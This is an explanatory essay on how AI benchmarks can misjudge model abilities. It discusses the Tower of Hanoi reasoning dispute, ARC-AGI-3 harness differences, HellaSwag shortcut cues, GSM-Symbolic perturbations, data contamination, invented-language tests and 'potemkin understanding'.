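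To move ten disks, you move the top nine to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the nine on top of it. Moving nine works the same way, and so on down to one. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but with ten disks the models almost never produced a correct list.

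Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named an AI model as its co-author. He made three objections:

- The models ran out of room to write, and some said they were stopping because the list was getting too long.
- Some items in another puzzle were impossible. In it, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions, and with six or more pairs and a boat for three there is no solution. The Apple team had counted every failure on these as a mistake.
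- When he asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one that worked.

Lawsen later said he had meant the paper as a joke and that it contained errors. The impossible items were a real fault in the test, but they don't explain the failures on smaller versions. The models already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips.

The objection that the models ran out of room is weaker than it looked. Models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At about ten tokens a move, the list for ten disks takes some 10,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. A model could have written the list once while thinking and again as its answer, with plenty of room left. At that rate, a correct answer would exceed the limit only with 13 or more disks, and the models had begun to fail well before that. Some models did stop early, but not because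 they had reached the limit.

Simple slips explain more, because a small, steady rate of error can make the score collapse suddenly as disks are added. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish a five-disk puzzle correctly in 73% of attempts, but a ten-disk puzzle in only about one attempt in 30,000. The Apple team found that Claude's first mistake with ten disks often came at around move 100, which is about what a 1% error rate would produce. But at that rate Claude should also have failed about a quarter of the five-disk puzzles, and it hardly failed any, so it must have slipped more often in the longer puzzles.

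### Is writing the program the same ability?

Lawsen asked for a program, so the model no longer had to write thousands of moves without a mistake, and the computer running the program would do that work. The Tower of Hanoi is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have written the program from memory, without working out how to solve the puzzle.

The original test had the reverse weakness. A person who understands the method may still lose her place somewhere in 1,023 moves. She could also get every move right without understanding the method, by following step-by-step instructions. In one experiment the Apple team gave the models such instructions, and the models still failed at about the same point. So the difficulty was mainly in carrying out the method rather than finding it.

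Writing the program shows that a model knows a method, perhaps only by heart, while listing the moves shows that it can follow one reliably over many steps. Someone could reasonably call either ability reasoning, and much of the dispute was about which one the word should mean. The Apple team had good evidence that the models couldn't follow a method reliably, but it didn't show that they couldn't understand one.

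A task could avoid both weaknesses by showing the model ten disks scattered over the three pegs in a legal arrangement and asking for the best next move. The answer is a single move, so errors don't accumulate, and the textbook program doesn't help much because it assumes that all the disks start in one stack. There are at most three legal moves, so a tester would need to ask about many arrangements to rule out guessing.

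Later in 2025, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues used a fairly small model to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, making more than a million moves without an error. At each step, the model saw only the current position of the disks and the previous move, and chose one move by a rule that the researchers had put in the prompt. The model attempted each step several times, and a vote among the attempts decided the move. This setup prevented the build-up of errors that had ruined the long lists. It also supplied the method, divided the task into steps and kept track of the disks, so the result shows what the whole system can do but gives little evidence about whether the model could have planned the moves itself.

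The Hanoi scores in the Apple paper are now more dated than the argument over what they meant. The models in the paper date from early 2025, and newer ones have long surpassed them. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for decades.

### Two setups for the same games

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the grid puzzles, is a collection of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a system needs to win compared with people, with fewer actions earning a higher score.

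In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on these games in one setup and 70.3% in another. Only the software around the model differed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes both results from ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the benchmark.

ARC Prize had explained the two setups in September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, when that earlier model produced a similar gap. The standard setup is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models and carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The adapted setup uses memory features designed by the model's own developer. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and, when the record gets too long, compresses it instead of relying on the model's notes.

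OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol played the benchmark's games without these features. The standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The model still had a record of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup dropped the oldest moves too. With both features switched on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

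ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize doesn't average its scores over several runs, so small differences within the right-hand column mean little. But the gap between the columns is far too large and consistent to be luck.

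As effort increases from low, the gap between the adapted and standard scores shrinks from about 80 points to 36. The adapted scores are all close to 100%, so the narrowing only reflects the rise in the standard scores, even though it looks like Hu and Frank's pattern, in which a model with more resources handles task demands better.

In the first row, where effort is "none", the adapted setup still raised the score by more than 60 points. If "none" means the model does no private reasoning, then keeping that reasoning can't fully explain the benefit, and much of it must come from the better record of what happened in the game. The standard score in this row is also higher than the one for low effort. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its reasoning in its notes, which the standard setup preserves.

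### What the adapted setup added

Neither memory feature gives the model new information about a game. The reasoning that the adapted setup keeps is the model's own, and the compressed record covers only what the model has already seen and done. ARC Prize ran both setups on games it doesn't publish, so the developer couldn't have built the answers into the software either.

When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 software made by hand for one ARC-AGI-3 game, it scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If the software had only removed an obstacle, it should have helped on the unfamiliar game too, so the 97.1% must have come largely from what the software's makers knew about the first game. OpenAI's memory features passed this kind of check, because they helped across many games that nobody had adapted them to.

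Other setups fall in between. ARC Prize also let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. Nobody told it how the game worked, but its programs did the searching. ARC Prize attributes such scores to the model and its tools together.

Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the adapted setup removed an obstacle. People who play these games remember why they made their last move. In the standard setup, a person would have to forget her reasons after every turn and start again from a list of moves and some short notes. If the benchmark is meant to measure whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game, having to forget is a task demand, and 100% is the better estimate of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do.

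ARC Prize can still defend the standard setup, because it is interested in a broader ability. That setup gives the model all the information it needs and lets it decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. If deciding what to remember is part of the ability, the adapted setup did part of the task for the model, and the 70.3% shows a real weakness.

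An experiment could show how serious that weakness is. The tester would stop an adapted run halfway through a game, ask the model to write down everything a new player would need to know, and then give only those notes to a fresh copy of the model in the standard setup. If the copy played well, the model could put what it had learned into words but hadn't done so without being asked. If the copy played badly, the model's private reasoning must have contained something that it couldn't or didn't put into its notes.

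### The best score or the same conditions

OpenAI wants benchmarks to use the same settings as its products, because those show what customers will get. Similarly, a test for a dangerous ability, such as helping with a cyberattack, needs to measure the most that anyone can get the model to do, because a low score from a bare setup would be falsely reassuring.

The problem with using a model's best score is that people can keep raising it by improving the software around the model. Nvidia built software that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. If every company may use its own software, a high score can reflect the work put into that software, which makes it hard to tell which model is better. The Next Web objects that OpenAI sells a model but earned the 99.9% with an assembled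 system, though it also notes that any developer can switch on the features OpenAI used.

ARC Prize's policy is to give all test-takers, human or AI, the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. That makes scores comparable, but the same interface can be harder for some test-takers than for others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and a model trained to rely on written notes would lose less when that reasoning disappears. The interface may not have been the same, either. After OpenAI published its results in July, The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had been testing OpenAI's models through an older type of connection that lacked features available for Claude. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, conceded that the models might not have been tested on equal terms. He would accept general-purpose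 settings, but not software built for the benchmark.

The choice of setup can change how AI models rank. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in that setup and 97.5% in an adapted one, which would move it from far behind both models to close to the top.

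ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which is sensible as long as people who quote the scores keep the labels. That didn't happen in September, when OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% in its opening paragraph and news reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which had made this comparison itself, later pointed out that the 7.8% came from the standard setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in that setup, so about 55 points of the difference came from the new model and the other 37 from the change of setup.

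## When an AI system gives right answers for the wrong reason

A model can pass a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is named after. Testers are more likely to miss this than to miss a capable model failing because of an awkward setup, since people rarely look for an explanation when an answer is right. Researchers have three main ways to check for surface cues. They can remove the question, change it, or try to find out how the model reached its answer.

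### Choosing an ending without the beginning

HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark from 2019, describes the start of a scene and offers four ways for it to continue. One question, headed "Roof shingle removal", begins with a man sitting on a roof. The choices are that he is wrapping a pair of skis, ripping off tiles, holding a Rubik's cube or starting to pull up roofing, and the last is correct. When HellaSwag came out, people got about 95% of the questions right, and the best models got less than half.

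Common sense shouldn't help much in predicting what happens next if you don't know what has happened so far. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, tested this on ten models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They first gave each model the whole question with each ending in turn, and took the ending with the highest average probability per token as its answer. They then deleted the heading and the description and had the model choose from the endings alone, though some endings kept an opening word such as "He". They compared the two answers to each question. They also asked the two largest models directly for the number of the best ending.

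On average, 68% of the answers stayed the same, ranging from 50% to 74% depending on the model and the method. With the eight smaller models, the researchers also replaced the description with "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as filler, and 55% to 71% of the answers stayed the same.

The models could do this partly because the wrong endings were badly written. HellaSwag's correct endings came from existing texts, while an early language model wrote the others. When Chizhov and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for flaws, it marked the correct ending as nonsense in 1.5% of questions and at least one wrong ending as nonsense in 84.5%. Length was another cue. One small model was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest, and 59% of the time when a wrong one was.

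The 68% is easy to misread, though. These are the results for Qwen 2.5, one of the two largest models, when the researchers went by its probabilities (they add up to 101% because of rounding):

| | Right without the description | Wrong without the description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right with the description | 60% | 24% |
| Wrong with the description | 2% | 15% |

The model scored 84% with the description and 62% from the endings alone, where guessing would give 25%. So the endings give away many of the answers, but with the description the model also got right about three in five of the questions it had missed from the endings alone.

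A model that gives the same answer with and without the description may still have used the description when it was there. Someone who reads about the man on the roof will choose the roofing ending, but might have chosen it without the description if the other three endings were gibberish. A model that scores 84% with the description and 62% without it must give the same right answer both times on at least 46% of the questions, whether or not it uses the description.

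The 62% is more informative than the 68% because it estimates *f*, the chance of passing without the competence. If *f* were 25%, a score of 84% would imply that the model had used the description to solve 79% of the questions. With *f* at 62%, the estimate falls to 58%. (Both estimates assume that using the description always leads to the right answer.) But 58% may be too low as a measure of competence, since it takes some common sense to reject an ending because people don't do such things, however the scene began.

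The researchers also released GoldenSwag, the 1,525 questions left after they removed the flawed ones. On these, the smaller models did worse than chance without the description, partly because the last filter had removed every question that at least seven of the ten models answered correctly without it. Testing models that weren't used in the filtering would be a fairer check.

Earlier common-sense tests had similar cues. In one question from the Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2011, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the model has to say what "it" means in "Now, I have to get it repaired." People usually talk about repairing roofs, not trees, so a model can choose "roof" without considering what happened. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues turned such sentences into nonsense that people couldn't be expected to answer. Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills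 can't be assessed by current tests* that a model called RoBERTa still got at least 60% right, where guessing would give 50%.

### Changing the wording, names and numbers

Deleting the question works best when there are answers to choose from, but a tester can alter almost any question. In a *language-inference* test, a model reads two sentences and says whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" implies both "Sweat built up upon his face" and "The sweat had built up on his face." In 2024, Arakelyan and colleagues reworded the second sentence in this way and tested six models. On sentences that weren't in their training data, the models changed up to 58% of their decisions, Ananya reports. The researchers had started with sentences that the models had got right. Some of those right answers were presumably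 lucky, so the researchers should have expected a few changes, but not as many as they found.

The best-known study of altered arithmetic problems is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the benchmark of primary-school arithmetic stories, into templates. If a story says that Anna has five apples and buys three more, the template has blanks for the name and the two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the answer becomes *x* + *y*. The researchers filled in the blanks in different ways to produce 50 new versions of the whole set. A model that understands the problems should do about equally well on every version.

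*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* lists the study's three main claims: models' scores varied noticeably from one version to another, fell when the numbers changed, and fell by up to 65% when the researchers added an irrelevant clause. In Anna's story, that clause might be "two of the apples were bruised." A model that then subtracts two is probably using every number it finds.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) challenges the statistics behind the claim about changed numbers. *GSM-Symbolic* treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact and tested whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from it. By that test, the difference was significant for every model except Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* argues that the original score is itself a sample, so the test should allow for chance in both the original and the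 new scores. A model that gets 90% of such questions right in the long run will score anywhere from about 84% to 96% on most sets of 100. *GSM-Symbolic* now concedes in an appendix that its results wouldn't be significant by that standard, but says extensive statistical testing wouldn't add much to its main point.

A small drop in score that luck can explain is not evidence of memorising or of anything else. A drop of 65% can't be luck, but it could be a misunderstanding. Arithmetic stories for schools seldom include a number that has no use, so a solver may assume that the bruised apples matter, much as children who watched an adult stretch a row of counters assumed that its length mattered. A tester could check this by warning the solver that some details may be irrelevant.

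*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the experiment with a statistical method that can allow for some questions being harder than others. When a model's drop was statistically significant, the researchers tried four other prompt formats to see whether the drop would disappear. They also tested whether larger numbers in the altered questions affected the models' performance, because harder arithmetic could cause a drop even in a model that had never seen the originals.

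Newer studies compare each altered question with its own original, which removes much of the luck. *TEMPER* (2026) measured what happens when a problem is told in emotional language. If the rewording breaks *a* answers that were right and fixes *b* that were wrong, the test statistic is

(a − b)² / (a + b)

With 40 answers broken and 20 fixed, the test statistic is 6.7. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty. On GSM8K, 13 of 14 models did significantly worse on the emotional versions. The exception was a very small model whose scores were low to begin with. On an easier arithmetic benchmark, only 5 of the 14 drops were significant, because most scores were too close to perfect to show much of a fall.

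*GSM-SEM* (2026) changed the meaning of GSM8K problems as well as their wording. The drop in accuracy depended heavily on how strictly the researchers filtered the altered problems. With no filter, accuracy fell by 1.1% for Grok 3, which could be chance (p = 0.17), and by 2.8% for GPT-4.1. With the strictest filter, it fell by between 12% and 14% for all five models. Some of this larger drop may have occurred because the problems left after filtering were harder.

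So models from 2024 and 2025 were somewhat less reliable on altered arithmetic problems than on the originals, but they still solved most of the altered ones. This is far from enough to show that they couldn't do the arithmetic.

### Changes that should alter the answer

Some changes to a question should leave the answer as it was, and others should alter it. A good test needs both kinds. Here are three ways a model might arrive at "eight" for Anna's apples, and what would happen to each if the tester changed the story:

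| How the model answers | Anna becomes Maria | Five apples become six | Two apples are bruised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works out the sum | Right | Right | Right |
| Recalls "eight" from its training | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Does something with every number | Right | Right | Wrong |

If a tester changed only Anna's name, all three would get full marks. Changing five to six catches the model that recalls the answer, because "eight" is now wrong, just as "the same" was wrong when the naughty teddy took a counter away. But it doesn't catch the model that uses every number. To catch that one, the tester would need to add a number that shouldn't affect the answer.

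The same approach could settle what the HellaSwag experiment left open. A tester could keep the four endings but rewrite the beginning so that the man is standing at the counter of a ski shop. The correct ending would then be the one where he wraps a pair of skis. A model that uses the description would switch to that ending, while one that goes by the endings alone would still choose the one about roofing.

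Some researchers have changed the rules of a problem rather than its details. Ananya describes a test in which GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62, first in ordinary arithmetic and then in base nine, where each place is worth nine times the place to its right. The answers are 89 and 100. GPT-4 did better than chance in both systems, but far better in the ordinary one. It must have done more than recall memorised sums, or it would have failed completely in base nine. It is less clear what the gap shows, since most people would also find base nine harder.

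Testing people on the same items can show whether a reworded test is simply harder. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell used puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqrs* change to?" They then made up alphabets by reordering some letters or replacing letters with symbols, which changed what came next in the sequence. Mitchell reports that people did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and the later GPT models they tested did substantially worse. The new alphabets therefore weren't much harder, at least for people, and the models had probably been relying on the familiar one.

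### Asking for the rule

A tester can also ask a model how it got its answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, the study mentioned earlier, Mitchell's group (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a rule as well as a final grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles that are simpler than those in ARC. Each puzzle focuses on one basic idea, such as inside and outside. The researchers sorted the rules by hand as intended by the puzzle's designers, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong.

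In one puzzle, colours are coded as arbitrary numbers, and the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different rule, which was to choose the second smallest of the numbers that appear least often. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, even though the numerical order of the codes means nothing. Both rules would give 5 for a row with the codes 2, 5 and 8, but if the row were 5, 2 and 8, the intended answer would be 2 and Claude's rule would still give 5.

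These are the rules that came with right answers when the models got the grids as digits:

| | Intended | Unintended | Wrong | Unclear or missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

About 27% of the right answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify 19% of people's rules. It would be about 9% if those rules were like the rest, and 26%, about the same as for o3, if all of them were unintended or wrong. People also saw coloured grids rather than digits, so they had no codes to put in order. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might have used some of the same shortcuts if they had seen digits.

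An unintended rule explains all the examples the model saw, so it isn't a mistake in itself. It matters because ARC's creator wanted to test for the basic ideas that people use, such as objects and their positions. Counting right answers will overestimate a model's grasp of those ideas.

The rule a model outputs may not be the one it used to produce its grid. The researchers checked whether each rule matched its grid, and it did in more than 90% of cases for every model. When the grid is correct, a match is weak evidence that the model used the rule, because the intended rule and the shortcut both produce that grid. A match is stronger evidence when the grid is wrong, because a rule the model didn't use is unlikely to produce the same wrong grid by coincidence.

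The stated rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's three rules all fell into the same category only 54% to 56% of the time. So a single stated rule may describe one attempt rather than the model's usual method.

A tester can avoid this problem by making the model use its rule. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave five newer models ARC puzzles, with five further tasks for each puzzle. The model had to write a program that carries out the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a final grid to a possible starting grid. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but completed all five tasks correctly for only 21% to 58% of them.

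Random errors alone would produce part of that drop. A model that does each job correctly 85% of the time, with its errors spread at random, would get all five right only 44% of the time. But the models also often contradicted a rule for which they had written a correct program. *PotARCin* counts this as a failure of understanding, though each job took place in a separate conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again from the examples. In some cases, it may simply have found a different rule the second time.

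Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, kept the usual task but had models apply each rule to ten new grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten right in only 23%. Unsolvable puzzles can't explain most of this gap, because for 69% of the puzzles at least one model got all ten grids right. A single right grid, which is what ARC usually counts, is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the whole rule.

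The researchers also recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, after it had read each puzzle's examples, and measured which puzzles had similar states. Puzzles that needed the same action, such as moving or recolouring something, tended to have similar states even when they looked different. In the middle of the network, a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle needing the same action than to that of one needing a different action 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still 72%.

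So the model does seem to represent what the puzzles have in common, at least for actions. But Mondorf and colleagues point out that they haven't shown the model uses this information to produce its answers. They suggest changing the internal state for one puzzle to resemble the state for another kind, then checking whether the model carries out the other action. That would correspond to Pfungst's last step with Clever Hans, when he gave the horse the signals on purpose.

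### When the test was in the training data

*Contamination*, the presence of test items in a model's training data, helps only the models trained on those items, whereas a surface cue in the question can help any model. Contamination is hard to avoid because developers collect much of their training text from the web, where most benchmarks are freely available. Ananya notes that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of the BIG-bench and DROP benchmarks. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check it for test items.

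A model can piece together an answer from similar questions and answers without having seen the exact question. Mitchell calls this *approximate retrieval*, a term borrowed from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. Changing the names and numbers does little to prevent it, since the model may know the usual pattern for that type of problem.

Chizhov and colleagues argue that contamination isn't the main reason so many HellaSwag answers stayed the same when the description was removed. Many of the unchanged answers were wrong, including most of them for three of the small models, and a model that had memorised the questions would have got them right. The argument is much weaker for the large models. When the researchers asked Qwen 2.5 for the number of the best ending, 67% of its answers were right both with and without the description, and only 3% were the same wrong answer. The model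 could have got some of that 67% right because it had seen the endings in training.

Errors in a benchmark can reveal contamination. Vendrow and colleagues, cited by Chizhov's team, found that at least 5% of GSM8K's questions have a serious fault, such as a wrong stored answer. A model that works out the sum correctly will not produce the wrong stored answer, so a model that matches several of them was probably trained on the answer key.

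Writing new questions is a more general check. ConceptARC's puzzles have been public since 2023. Mondorf and colleagues built a program that generates similar puzzles and used it to make 1,600 new ones. Eight models averaged 54% on the public puzzles and 31% on the new ones. Contamination may explain some of the gap, but the new puzzles weren't perfectly matched to the public ones. For example, the public counting puzzles usually ask for a separate bar that shows the count, while the new ones ask for coloured stripes drawn over the original grid, which may be harder. The models also ranked in a similar order on both sets. If some had memorised the public puzzles and others hadn't, the order should have changed more.

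Familiarity with a test's format can help a model even if it hasn't memorised any answers. Beger and colleagues took ARC puzzles and replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1. The digits were already arbitrary codes, so this shouldn't matter. But in two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. The researchers conclude that training on ARC had fitted the model too closely to the digits. Alternatively, rows of punctuation marks may be harder for a model to read, because its tokens may not line up with single cells. Replacing the digits with letters, or swapping them among themselves, would help distinguish the two explanations.

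### Invented languages

One way to avoid both contamination and familiar patterns is to test a model on invented material. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described rules of made-up languages to several models without giving any examples of the output. A *stochastic parrot* is a system that only strings words together according to how they usually occur, with no grasp of meaning. The researchers chose rules that go against the usual patterns, so that a model relying on those patterns would get them wrong.

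In one experiment, they used a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. Some prompts asked for an ordinary story and didn't mention the list. Others included the list but still asked for an ordinary English story. A third kind presented the letter pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table shows how much of a typical story consisted of the rare pairs:

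| | No list | List, but an ordinary story | Story in the new language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

The middle column helps check whether the models were just repeating letters from the prompt. If they were, both prompts with the list should have produced many rare pairs. The comparison isn't perfect, because the prompts also differed in other ways, but the gap in results is very large. Llama 3, which had no training in following instructions, didn't show a reliable difference between the two prompts.

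In the hardest experiments, models had to translate one invented language into another while following 15 or more rules at once. In one version, the correct answer consisted of digits and punctuation marks and shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3's translations sometimes matched the answer key exactly. Its typical score on the version with digits and punctuation was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

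The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. They couldn't search the private training data of models like GPT-4o, but it seems unlikely to have contained the answers.

Zimmerman's team concludes that the models can form abstractions based on meaning, but doesn't claim that this amounts to human-like understanding or to reasoning. The evidence for the conclusion is good, because an exact translation under 15 unfamiliar rules is very unlikely to be a false positive. The failures are weaker evidence that the models lack this ability, because unfamiliar symbols and long lists of rules are also task demands, and a model may lose track of one rule while following the others.

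Zimmerman and colleagues also conclude that established benchmarks are weak. They note that models which struggled with the invented languages, or close relatives of those models, have excellent scores on these benchmarks. GPT-4, for example, scored 95% on HellaSwag and 92% on GSM8K. They think the most likely explanation is that at least some of the benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to measure.

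They may be right about HellaSwag, but their own experiments are poor evidence for it. To show that a French exam is too easy, an examiner would have to find questions that pupils can answer without knowing French. It isn't enough that a pupil who got full marks then struggles to translate between two languages she has only just encountered.

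## Whether a test made for people measures the same thing in a machine

A French exam gives a fair idea of who knows French even if it has only fifty of the thousands of questions an examiner could have chosen. Short exams work because people's mistakes follow patterns. Children who failed Hudson's "more" question usually gave the size of the larger set, so a tester who knows about that mistake can identify most of them with one picture.

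A machine's mistakes may follow different patterns from a person's, ones the examiner did not think to check for. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalized this worry in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* and tried to measure how often models pass a test without understanding. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

### Why a few questions can be enough

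One example of a concept is the haiku, a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. An *interpretation* of the concept is a rule *r* that sorts every relevant text *x* into valid, r(x) = 1, or invalid, r(x) = 0. One interpretation, r₀, is correct. The set P contains every interpretation that people might hold, including r₀ and all the misunderstandings.

A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions, S, that a person can answer correctly only if they have the correct interpretation. Let P be the set of interpretations people might have, and let r₀ be the correct one. If r is in P and r(x) = r₀(x) for every x in S, then r = r₀.

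Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible sets of answers. If a test-taker might give any of them, the examiner has to ask all ten questions. But if people hold only the correct interpretation or one of two wrong ones, two well-chosen questions are enough to tell whether someone has it right.

Sometimes one is enough. Suppose some people think the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, and others think any three lines will do:

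| Poem | Correct answer | Person who expects 5-8-5 | Person who accepts any three lines | A machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-7-5, about a frog | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku | Haiku |
| 5-8-5, about a frog | Not a haiku | Haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| 5-7-5, about a fridge | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself, because both of the mistaken people call it a haiku. The machine correctly says it is not a haiku but then rejects the poem about the fridge, a mistake that a person who had passed the keystone would not make. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, and they call the question the machine gets wrong a *potemkin*.

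"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" shows that a keystone, a set of questions that people answer correctly only if they understand a concept, is also a valid test for models if models can interpret the concept in exactly the ways people can. The paper also says that exams are valid only if models misunderstand concepts as people do, which doesn't follow. A model could make mistakes that no person would make, and the exam would still work as long as those mistakes also led the model to answer at least one keystone question incorrectly. To show that an exam fails, a researcher has to find such mistakes in a model that passed.

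It's also hard to know which mistakes are human. Many people think a haiku has to be about nature, and someone who believes this would give the same answers as the machine in the table. If researchers count that misunderstanding as human, the 5-8-5 poem is no longer a keystone, and the machine's mistake is an ordinary one. Nobody has a complete list of the ways people misunderstand haikus, so researchers have to judge whether a mistake looks human.

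### Defining a concept and using it

In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a definition as the keystone. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined the concepts, and 94% of the definitions were correct.

The models then had to say whether an example fitted the concept, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it fitted or stopped fitting. The table shows how often they were wrong about concepts they had defined correctly. (The researchers double the error rate for classifying, so that guessing scores 1. These are the plain rates, and guessing would give 50% in the first column.)

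| | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

A model's correct definition of a concept didn't reliably show that it could use the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

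There is little evidence that people would do better. The researchers looked through the failures and found mistakes that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. But they didn't give the tasks to people, so it isn't clear how much of the 40% is peculiar to machines. Many people could define a Shakespearean sonnet but not write one, and the models also had to meet extra conditions, such as including the word "nectar" or using no adjectives.

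These conditions are task demands. In game theory, the models had to invent games whose payoffs, the amounts each player wins, met exact numerical requirements, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time. The prompt could ask for a symmetric game in which no number appeared twice. Taken literally, this is impossible, because two players who swap strategies in a symmetric game also swap payoffs, so every number appears for both players. This affected only one of the nine game-theory concepts, so it explains few of the failures. But when the models wrote examples of psychological biases, which needed no calculation, none failed more than 27% of the time, and Claude never failed.

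Classifying shows the reverse pattern. The models were wrong about 31% to 41% of the time on psychological biases and 9% to 27% on game theory. The definition determines the right answer in game theory, but for the biases the right answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists about a Reddit post, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

Another objection is that giving a correct definition is, by itself, a weak test. The researchers anticipated this and also required models to classify some examples correctly in order to pass. Models that passed this stricter test were only modestly more likely to get ten more questions right. But ten in a row is a demanding standard. A model that is right 95% of the time, with its errors spread at random, would meet it only about 60% of the time.

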